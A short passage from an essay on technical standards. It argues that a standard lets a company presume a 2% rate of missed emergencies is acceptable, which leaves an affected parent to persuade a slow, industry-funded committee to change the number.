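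A standard changes who has to persuade whom. Without one, a company may have to persuade a regulator that missing 2% of emergencies is acceptable. Once a standard lets the company presume that 2% is acceptable, a parent whose child was among the 2% has to persuade a committee to change the number. She can still do that, but the committee may take years, and most of the other committee members will be there because their employers pay for their time.
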